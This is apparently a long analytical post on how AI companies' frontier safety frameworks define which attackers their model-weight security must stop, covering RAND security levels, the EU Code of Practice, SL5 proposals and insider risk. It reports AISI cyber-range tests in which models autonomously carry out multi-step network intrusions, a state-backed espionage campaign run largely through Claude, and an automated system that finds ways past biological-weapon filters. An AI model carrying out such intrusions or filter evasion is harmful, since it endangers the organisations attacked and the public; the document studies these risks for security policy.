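The difference also matters before a theft, when a government is deciding which AI companies need help from its security agencies. An exemption shows the government which attackers a company's plans don't cover. OpenAI's wording doesn't show this, so officials would have to ask.

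### Four more developers

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* also covers Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Of these four, Microsoft and xAI described attackers in their 2025 frameworks, but neither tied its security requirement to a RAND level.

Microsoft's security for models it rates as high risk was meant to protect against most cybercrime groups and against insiders. That covers the gang and both employees. It doesn't clearly cover a rival's espionage team, though controls that stop the gang should also hinder the team.

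xAI aimed to prevent theft by a motivated non-state actor. The gang and the rival clearly fit. An employee acting alone probably does too, because nothing in the phrase requires the thief to come from outside, but xAI didn't make this explicit. On either company's wording, the intelligence service is not among the attackers the security must stop.

These aims may have changed. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, says in its report card, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), that xAI and Meta are among the companies that have since published or updated fuller frameworks.

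### The security goal in the EU's Code of Practice

Companies that operate in Europe have another reason to name the attackers they defend against. On 10 July 2025 the European Commission released a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that helps developers show they comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called its Safety and Security chapter "the clearest articulation to date" of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

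The chapter requires each developer to set a Security Goal that specifies which threat actors its security is intended to protect against, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The goal must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the developer expects, given what its models can do now and may soon be able to do. The Dutch organisation ALLAI notes that the appropriate security measures depend on this goal.

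The Code also sets out some of those measures. According to ASIS International, developers have to:

- prevent anyone from copying the weights to devices the company doesn't manage
- protect the weights in storage and in transit
- limit who can enter data centres, and inspect the sites for unauthorised people and equipment
- carry out background checks on certain employees and contractors

The Code would cover the gang and the rival's team as non-state outsiders, and both employees as insiders. A security goal that exempted everyone with access to the weights, as Anthropic's 2025 footnote came close to doing, would fit the Code badly. The Code covers the intelligence service only if the developer expects it to attack, so two companies with equally dangerous models could set different security goals and both follow the Code.

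The Code's third draft, from March 2025, appears to have given developers less choice. It seems to have set RAND's SL3 goal as the minimum and to have required developers to stop well-resourced non-state groups and insiders. The final Code doesn't specify a RAND level. Google's Security Level 2+ would probably have been too low for this model under the third draft, because Google places it below SL3. Level 2+ roughly matches what the final Code requires, because it is meant to stop non-state attackers and insiders.

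METR kept the stricter figure in its template, though it says the Code doesn't prescribe the template's risk tiers or the protections attached to them. METR proposes SL3 for a model that makes non-experts significantly more likely to succeed with chemical or biological weapons that could kill more than 100 people. The developer would need that security before developing such a model, so that a thief couldn't take the weights while the company was deciding whether to release the model. METR warns that even these measures "may not actually be sufficient", and suggests a higher tier for models that could bring experts up to the level of leading state weapons programmes.

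According to METR's summary, the Code's security requirement exempts any model that is less capable than an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense for theft, since a thief could download the more capable model instead. But as open-weight models improve, the requirement could lapse for an older model that is still dangerous.

### Do the public documents answer the question?

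A developer can tell the regulator more than it tells the public. Under METR's template, for instance, a company publishes summaries of its framework and model reports "as necessary". So an outsider can't conclude from a vague public document that the company has no Security Goal.

Google's public framework comes closest to specifying which attackers its security must stop, because a reader can find in it both groups that the Code names. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers insiders but doesn't identify any outside thieves.

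Anthropic's answer has become harder to find. In July 2025, when Anthropic explained why it intended to sign the Code, it argued that good policies have to be flexible and cited its recent update that "clarified which actors are in-scope for the ASL-3 Security Standard". That update exempted more insiders. About seven months later, Anthropic dropped the entire list of actors from its policy.

Anthropic now has a separate document for regulators, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to meet a California law that took effect in January 2026 and other legal requirements. When Anthropic announced the framework, it said that the document covers how it protects model weights, but it didn't say which attackers that protection is meant to stop. It also said that the law would prevent companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as models became more capable. The law can do this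 best when commitments are specific enough that someone would notice if a company dropped them.

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays a complaint from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that the compliance framework is weaker than the voluntary policy and has no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses models internally. If he is right, this also matters for theft, because a model is already worth stealing when Anthropic is using it only internally.

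### How could an outsider tell whether a thief would fail?

Even a clear goal only describes what a company intends. An outsider needs evidence about the defences to judge whether the gang would fail, and the companies release much less information about their defences than about their goals.

Audits are the most common kind of check, but an auditor can confirm that the controls exist without establishing that they are enough. The audit summaries that OpenAI promises to publish would be more useful if readers knew which attacker the auditors had been told to consider.

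A penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in, comes closer to showing whether security would stop an attacker. In its 2024 plans, Anthropic said outside testers would simulate sophisticated attacks, including attacks by insiders and through compromised software suppliers, but it didn't promise to publish the results.

A published test result could still leave much uncertainty about how likely an attack is to succeed. Suppose a company hires three teams, each with roughly the staff, time and money of RAND's OC3, and all three fail to reach the weights. Even if each attempt had a 63% chance of success, there would be about a 5% probability that all three would fail (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37). With ten attempts, a success rate of about 26% would give the same 5% probability that all would fail. But RAND's ceiling for an OC3 operation is $1 million, so ten tests on that scale could cost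 $10 million, and the result would apply only to the defences as they were at the time.

Anthropic has published this sort of measurement for a different danger. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated system that looks for ways past the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. Anthropic compared the system with entrants to its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find such weaknesses. The comparison covered eight questions on each of three generations of filters. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and equalled it in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

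A thief with the weights can remove the filters, so these results are not evidence about theft. A comparable test of weight security could similarly show who the attackers were, what they were trying to do, how long they had and how often they succeeded. A company could publish those results without explaining how the successful attacks worked.

Outside reviews of the companies' own risk assessments are another possible source. Anthropic gives its reviewers a nearly unredacted Risk Report and asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. But it chooses reviewers for their experience in testing models for dangerous abilities, and doesn't require experience in computer security. It may divide a report among several reviewers by subject, so it could give the security sections to a specialist, but the specialist would be reviewing Anthropic's account of its defences and might not test them.

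Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report includes a section on model weight security that such a reviewer could use. The section appears with the measures for blocking harmful actions by Anthropic's own AI systems, so the reviewer would have to ask separately about human thieves.

Employees are better placed than any reviewer to know how hard a theft would be. Anthropic shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, lets staff report possible breaches of the policy anonymously, and says it won't use non-disparagement agreements to stop anyone from raising safety concerns in public. These protections are useful, but a breach involving weight security is harder to report now that the policy no longer names the attackers its security must stop.

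### What disclosures can and can't show

If a company disclosed that a gang had stolen its weights, that would be strong evidence that its defences weren't good enough to stop that gang. The lack of such a disclosure is much weaker evidence that they are good enough, because the company may not have noticed a theft or no capable gang may have tried. It is weaker still for the intelligence service, which has good reason to hide what it has taken.

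Companies sometimes report their own failings. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it listed four shortfalls in how it had measured its models' abilities, including a set of tests it finished three days late. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing such small lapses, but these disclosures don't show whether it would disclose that an intruder had come close to the weights.

In the most recent disclosure, in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company had also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, to make the weights harder to steal, and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Amodei said that no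 security incident had prompted the delay.

Fixing 18,000 flaws must have made a thief's work harder, but those flaws were there until recently, while Anthropic was describing its models as protected under ASL-3. Most of them may have been trivial, and Amodei said the number was typical of what AI tools were finding across the industry. We would need to know how many of the flaws could have helped someone reach the weights to judge what the figure means for the ransomware gang.

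Better evidence may come from outsiders who work inside the companies. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and he proposes a law that would require testing and auditing. Mathur reports that under this proposal, government agencies or licensed outside organisations would do the testing, and regulators could block a company from training, using or selling a model. The power to block training would matter for weight security if the testers also assessed protection against theft, because a company needs its defences in place before the training run that produces the weights.

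### How the scorecards grade the frameworks

The Future of Life Institute's regular grades are the best-known attempt to compare AI companies. Its *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each a C+ for their safety frameworks, and Meta and xAI each a D+.

These grades cover each framework as a whole, including security, which probably explains why three companies that treated attackers so differently got the same grade. At the time, Anthropic still had its list of attackers, Google recommended only SL2 for models that help with weapons, and OpenAI named no attackers.

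The Future of Life Institute noticed the difference. Its *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), a table comparing the companies' frameworks with the EU Code's requirements, recorded that Anthropic's ASL-3 standard had "clearly defined threat actors within scope and out of scope".

By July 2026 the institute thought the frameworks had become fuller but still had "weak teeth". It wrote in its summer index that they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear rules about who decides. It praised Anthropic for its comparatively detailed framework and its commitment to outside audits, but recommended, among other things, that the company reverse a change it had made in version 3.0.

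## Are the reasons for leaving out state attackers sound?

When a model helps novices make biological weapons, neither Anthropic nor Google requires its security to keep out an intelligence service, and OpenAI doesn't say whether its own security should. The companies and their staff have given four reasons for leaving states out:

- States would gain little from the model. Anthropic relied on this until it withdrew its list of attackers, and Google reasons similarly about weapons.
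- No company can stop the most capable states, so a promise to stop them would be one it couldn't keep. Anthropic used this argument to defend its 2026 rewrite.
- The attempt would slow research too much for the harm it prevented. Google says this about cyberattacks and manipulation.
- One company's security achieves little if a thief can take an equally good model from a rival. Google and Anthropic both say this.

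In his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky gives the fullest defence of leaving out state attackers. He led Anthropic's work on the rewrite of the policy, though he says the views are his own. He thinks Anthropic can't protect its weights from state-backed attackers in the time it has, that trying would amount to a pause, and that pausing unilaterally would be a mistake.

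### Would a state keep what it stole?

The argument that states gain little from stealing a model holds if the state uses the model only for weapons and the model never leaves the state's control, but neither condition is certain.

RAND lists American intelligence agencies among the organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches, citing 2017 press reports about leaks at the NSA and the CIA. In the same year, the WannaCry ransomware, which RAND says infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, spread with the help of a leaked exploit widely attributed to the NSA. The attackers didn't need the NSA's skills, because someone else had already taken the tool from the agency.

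A state might also deliberately give the weights to an ally, a friendly militia or a domestic company. The company could train its own model on the stolen model's outputs and release it, and outsiders might never learn where its capabilities came from.

A hypothetical example with invented figures illustrates how much this could matter. In the example, a model can help novices make a known pathogen, and we want to estimate the probability that a theft this year eventually puts the model in the hands of someone who would use it to make that pathogen.

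| Thief | Chance of theft | Chance that the copy then reaches such a person | The two multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal gang, before the company improves its security | 4% | 50% | 2% |
| Criminal gang, afterwards | 0.4% | 50% | 0.2% |
| Intelligence service | 20% | 5% | 1% |

The gang is the bigger danger at first, so a company with limited time is right to deal with it first. After that, the intelligence service accounts for five-sixths of the remaining risk (1% out of 1.2%), even though it keeps its copy safe 95% of the time. The gang would be the bigger danger again only if the service kept its copy safe more than 99% of the time.

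The example is unfair to the companies in one respect, since security that stops a gang should also make theft somewhat harder for the service. A state also has strong reasons to guard a stolen model, because a leak would reveal the theft and could arm the state's enemies. But a 5% chance of a leak isn't high when the copy can leak at any time. A service with a 1% chance of losing its copy each year would reach a total chance of 5% in about five years, unless freely available models had caught up by then and made the stolen one irrelevant.

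So the exemption depends on how likely states are to let stolen weights spread, and neither Anthropic nor Google gives an estimate of that.

The state might also use the model for AI research. Google says that theft of a highly capable model makes it more likely that someone will misuse it "to achieve other critical capabilities". A model that is no use to a government's weapons scientists could still help its programmers build one that is. How much this would help depends on how far behind the state's own models are and how much computing power it has. For a state with good models of its own, a model that saves researchers a little time may not be worth stealing, but one that does most of a research team's work probably would be.

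### What RAND says is impossible

Anthropic's evidence that states can't be stopped is a sentence from RAND about SL5. RAND's 2024 report says rather different things about each level.

| Level | Meant to stop | What RAND says about reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | No statement that it is out of reach. Experts disagreed about details, with some wanting the list of measures slightly longer and others slightly shorter |
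| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading states | No statement that it is out of reach. It needs "significantly more compromises on productivity, convenience, and efficiency" than lower levels, and perhaps changes to how data centres are set up |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | "Currently not possible", and likely to need help from the national security community |

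Even for SL5, "not possible" has a limited meaning. RAND said in 2024 that companies couldn't reach SL5 with off-the-shelf products and that several of the measures still needed to be developed. But it left out any measure that would require novel research or whose feasibility was unknown, so it thought people knew roughly how to build the missing tools.

RAND's silence about SL4 doesn't prove that a company can reach it. One of RAND's SL4 measures is confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory while a chip works on it. In mid-2024, RAND described the technology as feasible in the near term but not ready for production. In its discussion of SL5, RAND also says that standard industry methods can't defend an internet-connected system against "a determined and capable state actor". A defender of the exemption could fairly argue that this describes many OC4 operations too. The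 Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* reports that some experts hold the same view about current commercial products.

AI companies have also struggled with the lower levels. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario of very fast AI progress, Dean (2025) guessed that OpenAI and Anthropic were at SL2 in December 2024 and that Google might be at SL3. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, put most AI companies at SL2 or SL3. Both estimates were made without inside access to the companies' defences, but they help explain why a security team might regard SL4 as remote.

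Still, the claim that states can't be stopped fits poorly with the claim that they would gain little. A state won't spend one of its few top-priority operations on a model that is worth little to it, so the company only has to protect such a model against the standard operations that SL4 is designed for. The impossibility of SL5 matters only for models valuable enough to justify a top-priority operation, and for those the company can't say that states have little to gain.

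Karnofsky mostly avoids this problem because he is discussing more powerful models than the ones that triggered ASL-3. But he moves between two claims. The first, which RAND supports, is that defences would have to be extreme "if model weights became a top target for the best-resourced state actors". The second is that, without a pause or something like it, there is no plausible way to protect weights from state-backed programmes in general within about two years. The second claim covers OC4 as well, and he quotes nothing from RAND to support it. It may be true, and he knows far more about Anthropic's security than outsiders do, but it rests on his own judgement.

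A company that can't stop a state can still make theft slower, dearer and easier to notice, as Anthropic's 2023 policy partly promised.

### What would it cost?

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much SL4 would slow a company's research. Nearly all the available figures are for SL5.

Two of them come from people who want work on Security Level 5 (SL5) to start now. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, proposes a national programme to develop the hardware, software, staff vetting and buildings that SL5 needs. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a draft standard from the Security Level 5 Task Force, a non-profit group of engineers and security specialists.

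| Source | What the estimate covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Protecting Anthropic's weights from state-backed programmes within about two years | A pause, "potentially for years", or restrictions with a similar effect |
| Dean | Going from level 3 to level 5 with top-priority government help | About 12 months |
| *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* | Reaching level 5 | Perhaps five years of research and development, with massive investment |
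| Nevo | Building full-scale SL5 data centres, owned by the government | Tens of billions of dollars |
| Thiergart and colleagues | Making SL5 available to AI companies | Ready by 2028 or 2029, then up to six months to switch on |

These estimates differ partly because they assume different things. Dean's 12-month forecast assumes a scenario in which China has just stolen an American model and AI is doing much of the work. He also polled security professionals anonymously at workshops, and they tended to think reaching SL5 would take more than six months, even with top-priority help from the government.

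The Task Force gives separate figures for preparing a secure environment and for using it. Preparing includes the cost of secure buildings, special hardware and a vetting programme. Using it includes the cost of moving researchers and models in and making them work there. Nevo argues that preparing doesn't in itself slow AI down, because companies wouldn't have to use the tools until a model called for them. Karnofsky mainly objects to committing to use them by a certain point. Both could be right, since a company could pay for the preparation now, carry on as usual, and still face an unpleasant choice in 2028 about whether to move its work into the secure environment.

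In its framework, Google weighs higher security against "costs to innovation" as though a company had to bear all of those costs as soon as it adopted the goal. But the heaviest costs come when the security measures are in use, and preparing early would reduce them, which weakens Google's argument. RAND also advises a company that needs several security levels within a few years to start on the slowest measures of the higher levels while it finishes the lower ones.

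Karnofsky raises a different concern, which deserves more attention. He isn't sure that protecting weights is the best use of a security team. He worries that ASL-3 drew effort towards a few prominent measures and away from the "unsexy" improvements that help against many kinds of attack. This is a good reason to fix ordinary weaknesses first, but a weaker reason to leave out state attackers indefinitely. Many of those fixes would also hinder states.

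Expensive requirements can also distort the tests that trigger them. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that Anthropic's models had not reached the ASL-4 thresholds, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* lists this pressure among the company's justifications for rewriting the policy. Lowering the requirement is one way to relieve the pressure, but another would be to let someone outside the company decide whether a model had crossed the threshold.

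### Does it help if only one company is secure?

One stolen model is enough to cause some harms. A terrorist group that wants help with a pathogen doesn't care whose model it uses, so if three companies have equally capable models, a thief will steal from the company with the worst security. Google is right that heavy spending on security by one of the other two would then achieve little.

But this argument holds only if the models are equally capable and the thief can choose among them. If one company reaches a dangerous capability six months before its rivals, there is nothing comparable to steal elsewhere until the rivals catch up. An engineer who decides to sell her employer's weights can't choose another company's instead, because she doesn't have access to them.

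Other harms depend on how the whole field behaves. For example, a careless developer could lose control of a system it built itself. Stronger weight security at Anthropic wouldn't prevent that, because no theft is involved, and might even make it more likely. According to GovAI's summary of Anthropic's argument, if Anthropic slowed down to add protections while others didn't, less responsible developers could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research.

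That is a serious argument against slowing down alone, but it also makes preventing theft more important. A company that justifies its speed by saying a careful developer should stay ahead has a particular reason to protect its weights, because they account for most of its lead and a careless competitor that copied them could catch up overnight.

Nevo starts from much the same facts as the companies but reaches a different conclusion. He says that AI companies bear only a fraction of the harm a compromised system could do, and that a company that invests heavily in security when its competitors don't will fall behind them. He sees this as a reason for the government to pay for the tools, run the hardest tests and perhaps require the protection. On his account, the problem of acting alone calls for collective action and doesn't justify leaving state attackers out of scope.

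Karnofsky doesn't really disagree with that. He thinks regulators would be right to conclude from Anthropic's rewrite that they "can't leave this up to the companies". But he rejects the hope that one company's restraint would inspire the others. He believes some developers not far behind the leaders would treat a leader's pause as an opportunity.

Some evidence suggests that rivals do follow a company that acts first, at least on measures less costly than a pause. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within a few months of its first one, and that some companies later copied its filters for questions about biological weapons. A company could test whether rivals would also follow on security by promising to meet SL4 only if two or three named rivals promise the same, which would leave it with no obligation if they refused.

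### Plans for keeping states out

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (April 2025) recommended that developers stop outsiders and insiders from stealing their critical AI software once a model might rapidly improve itself to catastrophic levels. It made no exception for states. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (February 2026) said that data centres for training frontier models face threats from capable states and sophisticated insiders because so much value sits in one place. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which drew on 21 experts, suggested a standard that starts at current best practice and rises in stages to security that can withstand sophisticated state attackers.

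The SL5 Task Force has gone furthest. It began in March 2025, and by that May it had about 40 people and wanted American AI companies to have the option of SL5 within three years (Thiergart, 2025). By the time it published its draft standard in March 2026, its technical group had grown to about 100 people, including security engineers from AI companies.

The draft is for a company close to automating AI research. It puts the models on a network with no connection to the outside world. Smaller "weight enclaves" inside that network hold the weights and run only code the company has tested and signed. Each enclave has a physical limit on how much data can leave it, and anything larger has to travel on encrypted drives.

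A foreign intelligence service that has infected a researcher's laptop can't use it to reach the isolated network, so it has to get malicious code inside some other way, perhaps hidden in a supplier's software. The enclave runs only code that someone has approved and signed. Even if the malicious code is approved and runs, the cap on outbound data stops it from sending the whole file quickly. The service could instead recruit someone with access to the building, but under the draft only people with the highest level of vetting can enter the most sensitive areas unescorted, and even then two people have to be present.

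Thiergart and colleagues partly answer the worry about cost by considering how the model will be used. They expect such a model to be more valuable for the company's own research than for serving customers, and a company that uses a model mostly internally loses less by cutting it off from the internet. They also let many research experiments run outside the enclaves, under looser rules.

They acknowledge that they don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, whether anyone can reliably detect training data that an attacker has poisoned, or whether long-distance links between sites can withstand attack by a state. If those links can't be secured, training one model across several sites may become impractical. Today's AI chips also fall short. For example, the protections on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend partly on the computer's main processor,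 and the commercial designs aren't meant to resist physical attack.

The draft's acknowledgements include Anthropic's Jason Clinton, OpenAI's head of security Dane Stuckey and a former head of security at Google DeepMind, though it says this doesn't mean they endorse all of it. Their involvement shows that people responsible for security at these companies thought a defence against top-priority state operations was worth designing when none of the companies' frameworks required one.

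Work on the standard has continued. Thiergart's team is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with AI companies, according to MATS, a research training programme where she is a mentor. For a workshop in July 2026, the US standards agency NIST (2026) scheduled talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND "SL3 Standard" and a government framework for data-centre security.

The best reply to these plans is that they may finish too late. Anthropic thinks AI could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, and the Task Force is aiming for 2028 or 2029. If both dates hold, the protection will arrive a year or two after the models that need it. Karnofsky would say that this is why a company shouldn't promise that protection. But the gap also gives a company more reason to start the slow work early and to reach SL4 in the meantime.

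### Do the same reasons cover insiders?

Anthropic's May 2025 amendment also left out employees with access to the systems that run its models, and most of the four reasons are weaker for these employees.

An insider would probably steal the model to sell or publish, so the harm would come from whoever received it, even if she had little use for it herself. She also couldn't take a rival's model instead if her employer's security were better.

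The claim that nobody can stop insiders is better supported. Karnofsky says people disagreed about what ASL-3 was for. Some thought it was meant to stop even technical staff with authorised access to the weights, which he calls unrealistic in the time Anthropic had. Others thought it set a lower standard that didn't cover sophisticated insiders, and he thinks Anthropic probably met that standard even without its limits on outbound data. Dean thought insiders kept OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2, because he assumed that around 1,000 of their employees worked with weights in their daily research.

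But RAND includes insiders in SL3 and nowhere says that this level is impossible. The size of the weights also makes them easier to protect from insiders. As IAPS points out, an engineer can't memorize them or pass them on in conversation, though a company might reasonably say that it can't stop her from leaving with a research idea in her head.

The best argument for the exemption is that security against state attackers would make researchers less productive, because they could reach the weights only through a narrow interface and with a colleague's approval. How much less productive depends on the interface, and RAND thinks a good one can greatly reduce the conflict between security and productivity. Anthropic has already accepted some of this burden by limiting outbound data, which Karnofsky calls "a pretty good bet".

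Insiders who work for a foreign government are harder to deal with. Dean assumed that about 0.5% of the people with access to a leading American company's most important research secrets were passing them to China, roughly the rate he gives for spies among the most important staff of the Manhattan Project. If the same rate applied to people with access to weights, and each person's loyalty were independent of the others', the chance of having at least one spy would be:

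| People with access | Chance of at least one spy |
|---|---|
| 50 | 22% |
| 200 | 63% |
| 1,000 | Over 99% |

The 0.5% rate is a guess, but the table shows why the number of people matters. Better vetting would lower the rate, and Nevo suggests that the government could help with screening, as it already does for nuclear power. But even at a fifth of that rate, a company with 1,000 people would have a 63% chance of employing a spy. It has to assume that it does and make sure that no single employee can copy the file.

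## Has AI progress made the attacker lists out of date?

In 2024 RAND described attackers by how many people and how much time and money they have, and AI companies still mostly assume in their frameworks that the thief is human. AI has since changed what a small team can do with a given budget. AI systems also now do some of the research at the companies that build them, which brings those companies closer to the thresholds for their strictest security, and they have their own access inside those companies.

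### Simulated break-ins

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network to see how much of an attack a model could carry out by itself. The attack, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to break in.

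AISI later built a harder test, Zero Energy, with stronger defences and no deliberately planted weak route. The table combines results from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The Zero Energy run counts come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

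| Reported | Test | Model | Runs in which it finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

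In April, Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives an earlier AISI figure of 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. Ten runs is a small sample, so a difference of one run doesn't mean much.

An attacker with a 30% success rate per attempt has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, if the attempts are independent (1 − 0.7⁵). Retrying only helps a real attacker if nobody notices the failures, and The Last Ones did not penalize a model for setting off alarms.

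The Zero Energy result is more impressive because the models had to work out for themselves how to get through. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that they formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this behavior in its earlier simulated networks. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. RAND gives an OC2 attacker, roughly a lone professional hacker, a budget of up to $10,000, enough for 59 such runs.

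### What a simulation leaves out

An AI company should be harder to attack than Zero Energy. The simulated network had automated protection on its machines, but no security team monitored it, and neither people nor AI responded to the intrusion. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. It had also switched off a Windows feature that protects login credentials, because the feature didn't work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services from the start. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's description of this as "a position of assumed compromise". The test is therefore better evidence of what a model can do after getting in than of whether it could get in.

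The goal was also much easier than stealing a model. The attackers had to recover one administrator's password hash, a short scrambled version of a password, whereas someone stealing model weights has to copy terabytes of data out of the company's network. A capable AI model can't make a speed-limited connection any faster, though it could look for one that the company forgot to limit.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as warning that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks by themselves.

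Real attacks so far provide clearer evidence that AI saves attackers labour than that it gives weak attackers new skills. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to run most of an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations and had breached a few of them. If Anthropic is right, the group already had state support, so the campaign wasn't a case of amateurs gaining a state's abilities.

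The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, and the AI tools didn't let them do anything that ordinary attackers couldn't. But the attacks were faster, more persistent and cheaper, which is still a problem for a company whose defences rely on criminals giving up and moving on to an easier target.

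### Which tier does a hacker with a good model belong in?

RAND defines its tiers by both resources and skill, but AI can raise an attacker's skill without raising her budget. A lone hacker with $10,000 has an OC2 budget, but with an unrestricted copy of a model like Astra she might manage some of what took a team of professionals in 2024. If her budget decides her tier, SL2 has become harder to meet because it has to stop a more capable attacker. If her skill decides it, she has moved up to OC3, and a company at SL2 no longer has to stop her.

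Google's case for Security Level 2+ on weapons depends on the assumption that people with low to medium resources probably can't steal model weights at the level of OC3. Google published the current version of that argument in April 2026, the same month that AISI reported the first complete run of The Last Ones. The argument weakens as the skill needed for such attacks becomes easier to acquire. But Level 2+ does include measures against well-resourced groups, so Google's recommendation may remain sound even if its argument weakens.

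Anthropic's 2025 list has a similar problem with the phrase "novel attack chain", which it used to identify the state operations that ASL-3 didn't have to stop. In Zero Energy, the Astra models produced more or less that, a sequence of steps devised for one target, for a few hundred dollars. States also aren't the only attackers who can use unknown flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes how the model found one in a widely used open-source database system and wrote a working exploit for it.

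If a criminal gang had used such a model to attack Anthropic through previously unknown flaws, it would have stayed in scope, because the policy exempted non-state groups only if they had state-level resources or backing as well as that skill. Anthropic would then have needed better defences to meet the same standard. But Anthropic's report on activating ASL-3 exempted "advanced persistent threat (APT)-level actors", so the gang could have dropped out of scope by getting better at hacking. A developer writing a new list should avoid exempting attackers for skill alone, because its standard would then cover fewer attackers as more of them become skilled.

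A criminal gang with a model that writes exploits still lacks the legal cover, wiretaps and human sources of RAND's OC4 attackers. So criminals and states still differ, but the quality of their software now accounts for less of the difference.

### How long the developers' lead lasts

A gang that wanted to use a commercial model to steal another model would have to get past its safeguards and monitoring. It could avoid both by using an open-weight model, but those are less capable. AISI found that open-weight models trailed the best closed models on cyber tests by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027.

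This delay favours the developers. A company that has just trained the world's best hacking model can use it to look for flaws in its own systems before anyone else has a comparable model, though this only helps if the company fixes what it finds. The lead disappears if someone steals the weights, because the thief can then use the newest model, without its safeguards, to attack another company.

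The frameworks may also be slow to catch up. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber task a model could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Google promises to review its framework at least once a year. At AISI's rate, the tasks models can complete would become almost six times as long between annual reviews (2^(12/4.7)). The estimate is uncertain because AISI's set has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and they cover only some of the skills a real attack needs. However, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did better than the trend predicted.

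### How close is AI to automating AI research?

The companies reserve their strictest security for models that automate AI research. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. A model would cross Anthropic's threshold by producing a sustained doubling in the company's pace of progress or by replacing all its researchers. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling, and a model that leads a quarter of the work under supervision is well short of replacing all the researchers.

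AI can lead a quarter of the research without speeding it up dramatically. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck, and that Anthropic describes this as an example of Amdahl's law, the rule that speeding up one part of a process leaves you waiting for the other parts. If 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). To double the pace this way, AI would have to eliminate half the work.

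This is only a rough guide. The share of the work that Claude leads may not match the share of time that work used to take, and Claude also helps with the work that people lead. The figure rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, so it could be very different by mid-2027.

The table shows what would follow for weight security if each company declared its threshold reached.

| Company | What it would declare | What would follow |
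|---|---|---|
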